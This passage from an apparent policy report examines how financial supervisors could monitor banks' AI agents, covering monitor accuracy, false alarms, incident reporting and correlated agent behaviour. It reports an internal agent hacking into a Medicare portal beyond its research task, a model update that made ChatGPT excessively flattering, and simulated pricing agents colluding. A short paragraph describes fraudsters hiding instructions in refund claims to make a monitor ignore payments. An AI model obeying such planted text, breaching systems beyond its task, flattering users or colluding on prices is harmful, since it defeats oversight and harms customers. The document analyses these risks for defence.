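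The bad loans might have increased anyway. The central bank did not choose institutions at random, and the ones it contacted were on average larger and less profitable, with less capital. But the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, and the result was similar when the researchers compared only institutions that resembled each other. The most convincing evidence is that the contacted banks downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to those that other banks had already given the same companies. The banks had probably been under-reporting loans that were already bad before the alert.

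Degryse and colleagues think banks became more careful because they realised how much the supervisor could see. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their reporting, although nobody had contacted them. The effect was stronger when experienced supervisors handled the case, so their skill still mattered with the software in use.

This finding supports supervising agents continuously, even with fairly crude tools. An email from the OCC about an odd rejection rate might prompt the refund bank to check its agent's decisions, even if the OCC's software can't tell which rejections are wrong.

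However, the study measures what happened after supervisors acted on an alert, not how many alerts were false or how many troubled banks the software missed. The 204 institutions also had only about 240 interventions between them, or about 20 a year, so people could investigate each one. As banks grew more cautious, they cut lending to companies that were behind on their payments by about 5%, and those companies' revenue and employment fell by about 1%.

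### Tools that save time

Other supervisors have described newer tools and experiments, with results that say less about whether supervision improves.

| Who | Task | Result | In regular use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator | Find misleading environmental claims in documents for green bonds | Analysis takes 10 minutes instead of 4 hours | Not stated |
| A central bank that Fernández and colleagues interviewed | Identify the main risks at a supervised firm and suggest next steps | A review takes less than a day instead of a week | Yes |
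| FCA | Handle simpler cases | About 6 minutes on average instead of up to 4 hours | Yes |
| Bank of Canada and BIS | Test how a general ChatGPT model manages cash in simulated payment systems | The model kept enough cash in reserve while limiting delays | No |

A July 2026 press release describes the FCA's tool, and Fernández and colleagues describe the others. Neither source gives error rates.

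The FCA's comparison also slightly favors the tool, because it compares the longest time a case used to take with the average time now. If a typical case used to take an hour, the time saved is 90% instead of 97.5%. Either saving would be a big help to an agency that supervises 35,500 firms, if the tool's answers are right.

The FCA could find out with fairly little work. Staff could decide a random sample of finished cases again by hand, without seeing the software's answer. At up to four hours each, the 59 cases needed to test for a 5% error rate would take at most 236 hours, and the 299 needed for 1% would take up to about 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of a full-time employee's year. They should sample most heavily from the cases where the software found nothing to pursue, because nobody may ever look again at a case it wrongly closes, whereas a person who is wrongly passed a case can correct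 the mistake.

Fernández and colleagues report that the central bank's risk-review tool finds issues that supervisors doing manual checks might miss. To measure this benefit, the central bank would have to have a second team review some of the same firms without the tool, then compare the findings. The time saved would not justify missing a serious risk that the week-long review would have caught.

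The FCA's most ambitious project, the AI "first responder" for spotting market abuse, has no published results yet. The FCA's chief executive said in his June speech that it was exploring the idea. A few weeks later, he wrote in the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) that it was "deploying" the system. Neither the speech nor the report gives the number of cases the system has found or how many turned out to be real.

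### Can any of these tools examine an AI agent?

None of the tools above reads the action logs of a firm's AI agents. Brazil's system reads accounts, and CONSOB's reads documents that companies write for investors. In the Bank of Canada experiment, researchers studied an agent's decisions, but they set up both the agent and the situations it faced. Reading a bank's logs from a live system, with thousands of real customers, would be much harder.

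Some supervisors have tools that check a bank's individual decisions, which is closer to what supervising a refund agent would require. Degryse and colleagues mention that the Bank of Spain analyses banks' credit files to find loans that a bank may have wrongly classed as healthy. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank report based on a survey of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, describes one authority's tool, which searches a bank's loans for losses the bank has not adequately recognised.

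A similar tool for refunds would read each customer's messages and decide the claim again, but it would be harder to check than a loan tool. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a supervisor can compare the loan tool's past judgments with what happened. A wrongly rejected refund claim may leave no such evidence, so people would have to decide a large sample of claims themselves to find out whether the tool worked well.

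Complaints could reveal some of an agent's mistakes without anyone reading its logs. Wellington and Resch describe a prototype for a central bank in the Middle East that reads complaints in Arabic or English, including scanned and handwritten ones, and turns each into a structured record within seconds. The central bank was still considering whether to put it into use. If customers of the refund bank complained, the OCC might use such a tool to notice that many of the complaints were in Spanish, but it would learn nothing about customers who did not complain.

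A few projects focus on firms' AI. The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Noor is meant to give supervisors methods for explaining how a firm's AI model reaches its results. Fernández and colleagues describe its purpose but report no findings. Mills recommends supervisory agents that would exchange information with firms' agents, but these are also proposals.

The software company Aveni has tested a product that is closer to a log reader. *Aveni Proves Real-time Agent Assurance in FCA's Inaugural Supercharged Sandbox* (FF News, 2026) is the company's announcement of a pilot in the FCA's testing environment. The product stress-tests AI agents before launch and monitors them afterwards. Aveni sells it to firms, however, so it would strengthen the bank's own controls. An examiner could check how the bank uses such a product, but the FCA would not be monitoring the agent directly. The announcement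 is also marketing, and a successful pilot by the seller is weak evidence of how many bad decisions the product would catch.

Supervisors' own AI agents mostly do routine office work, such as summarising meetings and helping staff write code. Fernández and colleagues say few supervisors have moved beyond prototypes and low-risk tests, although they cite another study in which about 28% reported some use of agents, including pilots. In the survey of 148 supervisors, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools.

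A 2026 survey cited by CGAP found that 59% of financial authorities and 65% of financial firms do not monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias. This is more worrying for the refund example, because it means that at many banks neither the firm nor its supervisor is looking for the kind of fault that made the refund agent reject so many valid claims in Spanish.

### What holds supervisors back

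The amount of text is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic used AI to search 481 million transcripts of its own models' work, far more than the refund agent would produce in a year. But Anthropic already had the transcripts in a form its software could read, and it had the computers and engineers needed to search them.

Many supervisors lack some or all of these. A private company that reviewed how Mongolia's financial regulator worked found staff using Excel for core tasks, with many manual steps and few checks on data quality. The regulator had not digitised its complaint handling, according to Wellington and Resch. At authorities like this, an AI tool would have little data to work with until someone replaced the underlying systems. CGAP says the main difficulty for authorities in emerging economies is fitting AI into their existing IT.

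Gambacorta and colleagues describe early trials as limited mainly by whether the technology works, the data exist and the law allows the project. When supervisors try to put a tool into daily use, poor data, a lack of skilled staff and tight budgets become bigger problems. This may help explain why so many AI tools remain prototypes. Fernández and colleagues looked at a catalogue of 390 suptech tools and found that supervisors had put 61% of the 304 that involved AI into use, compared with 76% of the others.

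CGAP collects survey figures on several of these obstacles:

- **Procurement:** 39% of all authorities call their purchasing process a major problem, even when they have the money.
- **Skills:** In emerging and developing economies, 41% cite limited IT capacity and 40% cite limited data-analysis skills.
- **Budgets:** 60% of authorities in those economies worry about inadequate budgets, compared with 36% in advanced economies.
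- **Law:** More than 60% of authorities in those economies name data protection, privacy and security among the top barriers to AI, and 35% of those the World Bank surveyed face legal barriers to using cloud services.

The OCC is in a much better position than most of these authorities because it has the right to see a bank's records and holds more than a year's spending in reserve. Slow purchasing could still be a serious problem. If an agency takes 18 months to buy a monitoring tool, the AI model inside may be several generations old by the time anyone uses it. A contract that lets the agency change models would help, but staff would have to retest the tool after each change, as they expect banks to do with their agents.

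Better AI might ease the skills shortage. CGAP suggests tools that turn a plain-language question into code, so an examiner could search a log without knowing how to program. She would still need to recognise when the search had missed something. If she asked for all rejected Spanish-language claims and the tool found only those the bank had labelled "Spanish", she might not realise that a third of the claims she wanted had no label.

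Supervisors also have to defend their decisions to firms and courts, which limits the models they are willing to use. Fernández and colleagues found that supervisors prioritize accountability and accuracy over raw performance. This caution is sensible, but it means a bank may be using a more capable model than its supervisor is.

Organisation seems to matter too. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with formal strategies for digital transformation, data and suptech use about 20 more suptech tools on average than those with none of the three. Having a dedicated suptech unit was the factor most closely linked to the number of tools in use. But well-funded authorities with enthusiastic leaders would probably have more strategies and more tools, so writing a strategy may not achieve much by itself. The number of tools is also a poor measure of success. The headline of Central Banking's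 *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) suggests that some supervisors share this concern.

### When the supervisor's tool makes the same mistake

One risk of these tools is that they may make the same mistakes as the AI they monitor. CGAP warns that most leading models learn mainly from English text and may misread other languages. The refund agent wrongly rejects about eight Spanish-language claims a day. Suppose the OCC has a monitor that decides each rejected claim a second time and normally recognises 80% of wrong rejections. If its errors were unrelated to the agent's, it would flag six or seven of the eight. But if it ran on the same model and misread the same Spanish phrases, it might flag none, and the OCC would conclude that the agent was working well.

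Using another provider's model would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models from different companies may have learned from similar text. The supervisor could test the monitor on claims that people have already decided, in each language that customers use. An examiner would run the same test on the agent, but it is at least as important for the monitor because the supervisor would rely on the monitor at many banks.

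Sharing a provider can also cause both systems to fail at once. Boeddu and colleagues found that most authorities in emerging economies rely on outside companies for critical IT and AI services, typically a small group of global vendors. CGAP notes that when those vendors also serve the supervised firms, an outage or cyberattack could hit both sides. The OCC could lose its monitor on the same morning that the refund bank lost its agent and had to decide 800 claims by hand.

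A supervisor can avoid some of this dependence by running its own model. South Korea's central bank has one on a network with no outside connection, according to Fernández and colleagues. But independence may slow a supervisor down. They say the BIS research found that authorities using public cloud services were roughly 47% more likely to have working AI tools. That estimate is rough because only five of the 45 authorities that answered the question about cloud services relied on the public cloud. The link may also exist simply because authorities that are keen on AI are keener on the cloud.

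Outsiders may also try to fool the tools. CGAP mentions people corrupting the data a model learns from and hiding instructions in text that an AI tool will read. A monitor that reads refund claims would be exposed to such instructions, since some claims come from fraudsters. A customer who can get the agent to pay might include a sentence that makes the monitor ignore the payment. The monitor should therefore also use information the customer can't write, such as the amount and the payment history.

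Even a good tool can make its users worse at their jobs. Reed and colleagues, Boeddu and colleagues, and CGAP all worry that people will defer to AI. CGAP adds that supervisors could lose expertise and concentrate on whatever the data cover. Several authorities in the World Bank's research insist that people make the final decision and be able to explain it. That is a good rule, but an examiner who has only read the software's list of risks may not know enough about the bank to disagree with the software.

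A supervisor can guard against this by doing some reviews without AI. Suppose the central bank with the risk-review tool does 100 reviews a year. At five working days each, they used to take 500 days, and with the tool they take at most 100. If staff repeated five of them from scratch, without seeing the tool's results, that would take another 25 days. The central bank would keep most of the time it had saved, find out what the tool was missing, and still have people who knew how to do a review without it.

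## Would continuous monitoring lead to timely action?

A supervisor that watches agents all the time, as Mills proposes, should learn of problems sooner than one that visits once a year. But customers benefit only if somebody then identifies the real problems among the false alarms and acts on them.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a supervisor monitors a thousand agents, each as busy as the refund agent. Together they take 5 million actions a day, of which 50 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It produces 45 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

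At five minutes each, checking the alerts would take 420 hours a day, or about 53 people working eight-hour shifts. On average, each person would find a real problem less than once a shift, and many would probably start to skim. A monitor that caught more of the harmful actions would barely change this, because nearly all the alerts come from the 5 million harmless actions. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 110,000 harmless actions.

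The obvious remedy is a second automated stage that rereads the alerts and passes on only the convincing ones. The rates in the last two rows of the table are assumptions.

| Screening | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Harmful actions missed | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5,045 | 45 | 0.9% | 5 | 420 |
| Second stage keeps 90% of real alerts, drops 95% of false ones | about 290 | about 40 | 14% | about 10 | 24 |
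| Second stage keeps 80% of real alerts, drops 99% of false ones | 86 | 36 | 42% | 14 | 7 |

The two-stage setup in the middle row requires three people a day instead of 53, but it misses roughly 1,600 more harmful actions a year. These figures may also be optimistic, because the only harmless actions that reach the second stage are those the first monitor wrongly flagged, which are harder to clear than ordinary ones. If both stages run on the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes.

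If the banks checked the alerts themselves, each would have about five a day from its agent, which would take one employee 25 minutes. The supervisor could then test whether the banks really investigate their alerts. It could also look for groups of alerts with a common cause, such as a sudden rise in rejected Spanish-language claims, where a single investigation deals with hundreds of cases. The false-alarm problem is worst for a supervisor that tries to find rare, unrelated bad actions by itself.

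### How accurate are automated monitors?

Published tests of AI models that judge other agents' actions are encouraging in some ways but much too small to show a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is the study closest to the refund agent case. It simulated a customer support desk and inserted single errors into correct runs, so that all 400 runs had a known label. A fairly small judge model was first given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four kinds of error that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every error of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

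A monitor therefore needs the agent's steps as well as the outcome. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is still far from enough evidence for the supervisor, because the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. A thousand refund agents handle about 830,000 claims a day, so a 3.6% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct runs with no false alarms.

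*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found similar results for medical agents. Researchers inserted eight kinds of error into correct runs of agents that work with patient records, then asked six AI models to judge the 416 faulty runs and their correct counterparts. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full run, their score for telling faulty runs from correct ones reached 0.75, and seeing the record system's actual responses improved it by 0.39. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record detected 97% of the errors. But rules help only if someone has written the right ones. The test's original grading software passed all 38 runs in which the researchers had made the agent skip a laboratory check.

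*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) also supports combining the two methods. Its AI judge and rule-based checks rarely disagreed, but when they did, the judge had rated a run safe even though the rules had detected a harmful change, such as a leaked document. At the refund bank, rules could check whether the agent asked for a missing receipt, and an AI judge could assess whether the receipt supports the claim.

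In *SIRAJ* (2025), people labelled 100 runs of agents under attack as safe or unsafe, and an AI judge agreed with them on 94. That is good enough for comparing agents in a test where unsafe behaviour is common, but it might not be for daily monitoring. If just one of the six disagreements was a false alarm, and that 1% rate held in daily use, the thousand agents would generate about 50,000 false alerts a day.

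Today's best models probably judge better than the ones in these studies. A bank can test this by running a monitor on its own agent for a month and having staff check the results.

### A record of every trade

US securities regulators already have a database of almost everything that happens in their markets, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). On a typical trading day, it records hundreds of billions of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options. According to Grygo's *SEC implements cost savings plan for CAT system*, demand for it grew out of the 2010 Flash Crash, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

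The CAT is more useful for reconstructing events than for stopping them. Firms generally report a day's events by the following morning, and investigators search the data when they have a question. In 2022 the SEC used the CAT to identify the pattern of trades in an alleged $47 million scheme, in which a trader had profited for years from advance knowledge of an investment manager's orders.

It has also cost far more than planned. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 estimate was $55.8 million a year, while the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reported that building the system had cost over $500 million. But at 300 billion events on each of 250 trading days, $248 million comes to only about $3 per million events. At that rate, storing 5 million agent actions a day would cost far less than paying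 53 people to read the alerts.

Paying for the CAT has been a political problem as much as a technical one. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out its funding plan after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group. The SEC began cutting costs that September, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). In March 2026 it cut them further with a spending cap, later processing deadlines and permission to delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC also limited functions that regulators seldom used.

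The SEC put the total savings at up to $94.1 million against the 2025 budget, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, roughly half of which goes to cloud hosting. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) lists cloud hosting costs of $21.4 million for the first quarter and $18.7 million for the second.

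Some of these cuts seem sensible, since a function nobody uses does not protect investors. Deleting old data is riskier, because a scheme that ran for six years would then be hard to trace to its beginning. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the industry association SIFMA, criticises the system's privacy risks and cost overruns and argues that the SEC should pay for it from its own congressional budget. A supervisor planning a permanent feed of agents' logs should expect the same disputes over who pays and who holds customers' data.

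### Money-laundering alerts

Banks have run large-scale automated monitoring for money laundering for decades. Their software flags unusual transactions, staff investigate, and the bank sends the government a suspicious activity report if it can't explain them.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 reports, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports brought any follow-up from law enforcement. If both figures held everywhere, about one alert in 600 would lead to follow-up from law enforcement.

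The banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful. A lack of follow-up also doesn't prove that a report was useless, because investigators can search the reports without telling the bank that wrote them. The GAO estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The system therefore seems to produce a valuable archive along with a very large number of false alarms.

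An archive is much less help to a customer whose claim an agent has just rejected. Even when monitoring is continuous, the response can take months. US banks, for example, generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, and another 30 if they have not identified a suspect. At eight wrongly rejected Spanish-language claims a day, the refund agent would make about 240 more mistakes in 30 days.

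### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had $212 billion in assets and served mainly technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew over $40 billion. Its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had plenty of information about the bank. A 20-person team combined examinations with what the Federal Reserve calls "continuous monitoring", which included regular meetings with managers and reviews of the bank's internal risk reports. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks.

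Examiners were slow to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, in 2020, 2021 and 2022 they identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. They passed these on only as written advice or spoken observations, and made no formal finding until November 2022. Staff also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, called a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

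The official reviews disagree about why. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's management first, then its own supervisors for underestimating the risks and not getting them fixed quickly. It also blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks and less assertive supervision after a 2018 law. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. The Fed's inspector general focused more narrowly on the examiners, saying they should have looked harder at what rising rates would do to SVB's investments (Banking Exchange, *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*).

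*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported in September the preliminary findings of a new review that Bowman commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed the delay on unclear authority and a culture in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act wrongly, and it rejected the idea that looser rules were the cause.

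This review warrants caution. The Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a June letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the Fed official behind the looser rules. Bowman had voted for those rules, and the review clears Quarles of responsibility.

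Bowman also said in October that none of the 54 findings had required SVB to address its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). That is true only in a narrow sense. Six findings from November 2021 concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but they required better plans, limits and stress tests rather than more cash. A witness similarly argued before the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been assertive about the wrong things.

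Both Fed reviews found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and that confusion over who could decide slowed them down. Continuous data would not have resolved that confusion, and it might have lengthened the delay, because a supervisor with a daily feed can always wait for another week of figures. The 2023 review criticised staff for continuing to gather evidence while the bank deteriorated.

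Rosengren and Comati (2026) think the problem goes beyond SVB. They argue that US bank supervisors act aggressively once risks turn into losses, but not when banks first take the risks. An agent that wrongly rejects refunds may never cause the bank such losses.

### Wells Fargo

The OCC's failure at Wells Fargo is closer to the refund example, because customers bore much of the harm. Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices* reported that employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 2 million accounts that customers had not asked for, and that the bank paid a $185 million fine in September 2016.

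The OCC had known of warning signs for more than six years. At a meeting in January 2010, its examiners asked a senior Wells Fargo executive about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming their sales incentives. She answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that examiners looked further into the cause.

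The OCC planned to sample and test the bank's incentive pay in 2011 and again in 2013, but did not do so in either year. In 2011, it cut a 66-day review to a 20-day look at the work of the bank's auditors. In 2013, its examiners wrote that the complexity of the business and "limited examination staffing" had kept them from fully assessing the bank's consumer protection programme. They put off the testing until 2015.

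Even a formal finding did not get Wells Fargo to fix how it managed complaints. In March 2010 the OCC told the bank to build a company-wide system for managing them. In October 2013 examiners closed that finding before the bank had finished the work and moved the unfinished part into a broader finding about risk management. The bank still had not corrected the problem when the OCC included it in a formal order in 2016.

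The OCC review blamed examiners for checking whether the bank had processes rather than what those processes were finding, for reaching conclusions without testing complaints, and for failing to follow up. The Treasury inspector general's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2021) reached a compatible conclusion, that a proper process for handling whistleblower complaints could have revealed the rise in complaints sooner, according to American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’*.

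The OCC's current emphasis on material financial risk would help more with another SVB than with another Wells Fargo, because the unwanted accounts did not threaten Wells Fargo's survival and the $185 million fine was small for a bank of its size. The more useful lesson for an examiner reviewing the refund agent is to look at individual alerts. A dashboard can show 100% of alerts closed within two days even if staff closed every alert about Spanish-language claims without reading the claims.

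### Incident reports

A supervisor can also require firms to report serious failures, which takes far less work than watching every action. If each of the OCC's 961 banks reported ten AI incidents a year and an examiner spent an hour on each, this would occupy about five full-time examiners. But a firm can report only what it has noticed, and may report it late.

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government system shows where the time can go. The agent was an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released to parliament:

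- **19 June:** The agent hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
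- **11 September:** Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the vulnerability.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved up to 54 of those days. OpenAI already knew about the breach during the next 29, and the Australian government took the last nine. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The breach may also have been part of a larger one. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*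 (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

A legal deadline would address the 29 days. US banks already have to tell their federal supervisor about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. But the 36 hours start only at that determination, so the rule doesn't address the 54 days, and a bank that investigates slowly has longer to report. The rule also mainly covers incidents that disrupt a bank's operations, and an agent can reject valid claims without disrupting them. A rule for agents would need its own triggers, such as any payment above the agent's limit or any fault that affected more than 50 customers.

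The supervisor also has to be ready to respond. It could give banks a contact who is on duty at night, and occasionally send a test report to see how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision.

### The power to suspend an agent

Pre-set limits can block a bad payment without anyone's approval. For faults that no limit covers, a supervisor may need to order a bank to stop its agent, and the usual procedure is slow. If a US bank contests a cease-and-desist order, the hearing must by law be set for 30 to 60 days after the notice.

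The OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. But the OCC has to show that, before the normal procedure ends, the conduct is likely to cause serious damage such as insolvency, a significant loss of assets or earnings, or harm to depositors' interests. Fraudsters draining money through the $50,000 gap in the refund agent's limits could well meet that test. Wrongly rejected claims are a harder case, although the OCC might argue that they harm depositors. In the UK, the FCA can impose restrictions on a firm with immediate effect when it considers this necessary.

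A workable supervisory power over AI agents would probably cover customer harm explicitly and let a named official order a short pause, perhaps for 72 hours, without first seeking consensus. A more senior official would then have to confirm the pause or let it lapse. This would address the confusion over authority at SVB.

Suspension makes sense when the chance that an alert is real, multiplied by the harm suspension would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm a needless suspension would cause. A single monitor produces 111 false alerts for every real one, so the harm prevented would have to be more than 111 times the harm caused. With the more selective second stage in the table, it would have to be only more than 1.4 times. Automatic suspension on a raw alert would therefore be a mistake in most cases, and a person should look at the evidence first.

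A wrongful suspension can do serious harm. Without enough staff to replace the refund agent, the bank could miss legal deadlines for hundreds of customers. Stopping the agent abruptly could also leave some claims half finished. If the agent had credited an account but not yet updated the record, an employee might pay the customer again.

Narrower orders are much less disruptive. For the June fault, the supervisor could have the bank hold only the agent's rejections of Spanish-language claims until an employee had checked them. There are about 17 of those a day, so at three minutes each the checks would take less than an hour, and the rest of the agent's 800 daily claims would go through as usual. If the alert turned out to be false, the bank would have lost only that staff time. An official who can give such a limited order has much less reason to wait for more evidence.

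## Can examining one firm at a time reveal risks shared by many?

An order to hold one bank's Spanish-language rejections protects only that bank's customers. The refund agent's fault came from a new version of a model that the bank rents, and the provider probably has many other customers. If 200 similar banks had switched to that version in June, their agents would together reject about 1,600 valid claims a day. Each bank's examiner might correctly conclude that the bank had failed to retest its agent, without anyone realising that all 200 agents had the same fault.

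Some problems arise only from interactions between firms. Two insurers' pricing agents could each follow their instructions and still push prices up by reacting to each other.

### How much firms share

The Bank of England and the FCA survey UK financial firms' use of AI every two years. In the 2026 survey, outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In the 2024 survey, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*. More firms may rely on the same models than this figure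 suggests, because products from different suppliers can run on the same model.

In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. People notice an outage within minutes, but a bad model update is harder to notice because the agents keep working. If an agent rejects a customer's claim, the customer can't tell that customers of other banks have the same problem.

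A closer precedent is OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT, which made the model excessively flattering and was withdrawn within days. The incident involved a consumer product rather than banks' agents, but it shows that one update can change a model's behaviour for a very large number of users at once.

### Agents that act alike

Researchers have tested whether different models make similar mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they set aside the trading that the gap between an asset's price and its fair value could explain, and compared what was left. If N agents trade together, the variance of their average leftover behaviour is

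(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the part divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was about 0.010. Ten unrelated agents would remove 90% of the variance by cancelling each other out, but ten agents as similar as these would remove less than half.

More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider had no significant effect on how similarly models behaved. Requiring banks to spread their business across several providers might therefore limit the damage from an outage without making agents' decisions much more varied. But this is thin evidence, because seven models give only 21 pairs, and weaker models may match each other less simply because they answer more erratically.

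Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset. With accurate information, the AI traders brought the price closer to fair value than random traders did. The researchers then had every agent read commentary claiming the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow what they read.

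Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash about as deep as the 2010 Flash Crash. The crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when they added 400 agents that tended to sell as prices fell. An examiner who tested one of those agents might well consider its selling prudent. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed the effect, which supports building in such limits. The result depends on the model, since one of the three they tested never traded on price changes alone.

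Agents that share a model don't always act together. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), simulated investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Agents that had learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. Identical language models never withdrew from a healthy fund, but when its condition was middling, some withdrew and others didn't, because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. A supervisor therefore can't infer herding just from a list of which firms use which model.

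### Agents that respond to each other

Pricing experiments show how two agents can produce a bad result together even when neither has an obvious fault. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They instructed "patient" sellers to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
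|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices are a more plausible danger where two or three similar sellers dominate than in a market with dozens of banks. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that agents in earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues reached high prices without being told to collude. An examiner who read those agents' instructions would find nothing improper.

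Testing the model as well would not be enough to predict prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices also depended on how sellers set up their agents and which rivals they faced. Agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, but agents that planned less often, using summaries of their own profits, moved toward competitive prices when they faced each other.

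In *Machine Spirits* (2026), advanced models that had traded on an asset's underlying value began following price trends when they encountered trend-following agents. Testing one agent alone would miss this change.

All of these effects come from simulations. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, notes a lack of studies of many agents' impact on markets at scale. Supervisors' expectations for real markets are still forecasts. Mills warns that a change in a widely used model could spread rapidly. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI "could amplify volatility", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. But in April she told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though she added that the risks could grow rapidly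 (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

### Supervisors' access to model providers

The company that built a model is usually the best place to investigate a fault in it. Four sets of powers could give public bodies access to these companies.

| Powers | What they allow | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Require information, self-assessments, scenario tests and incident reports; make and enforce rules | Nine companies designated, none a specialist AI developer |
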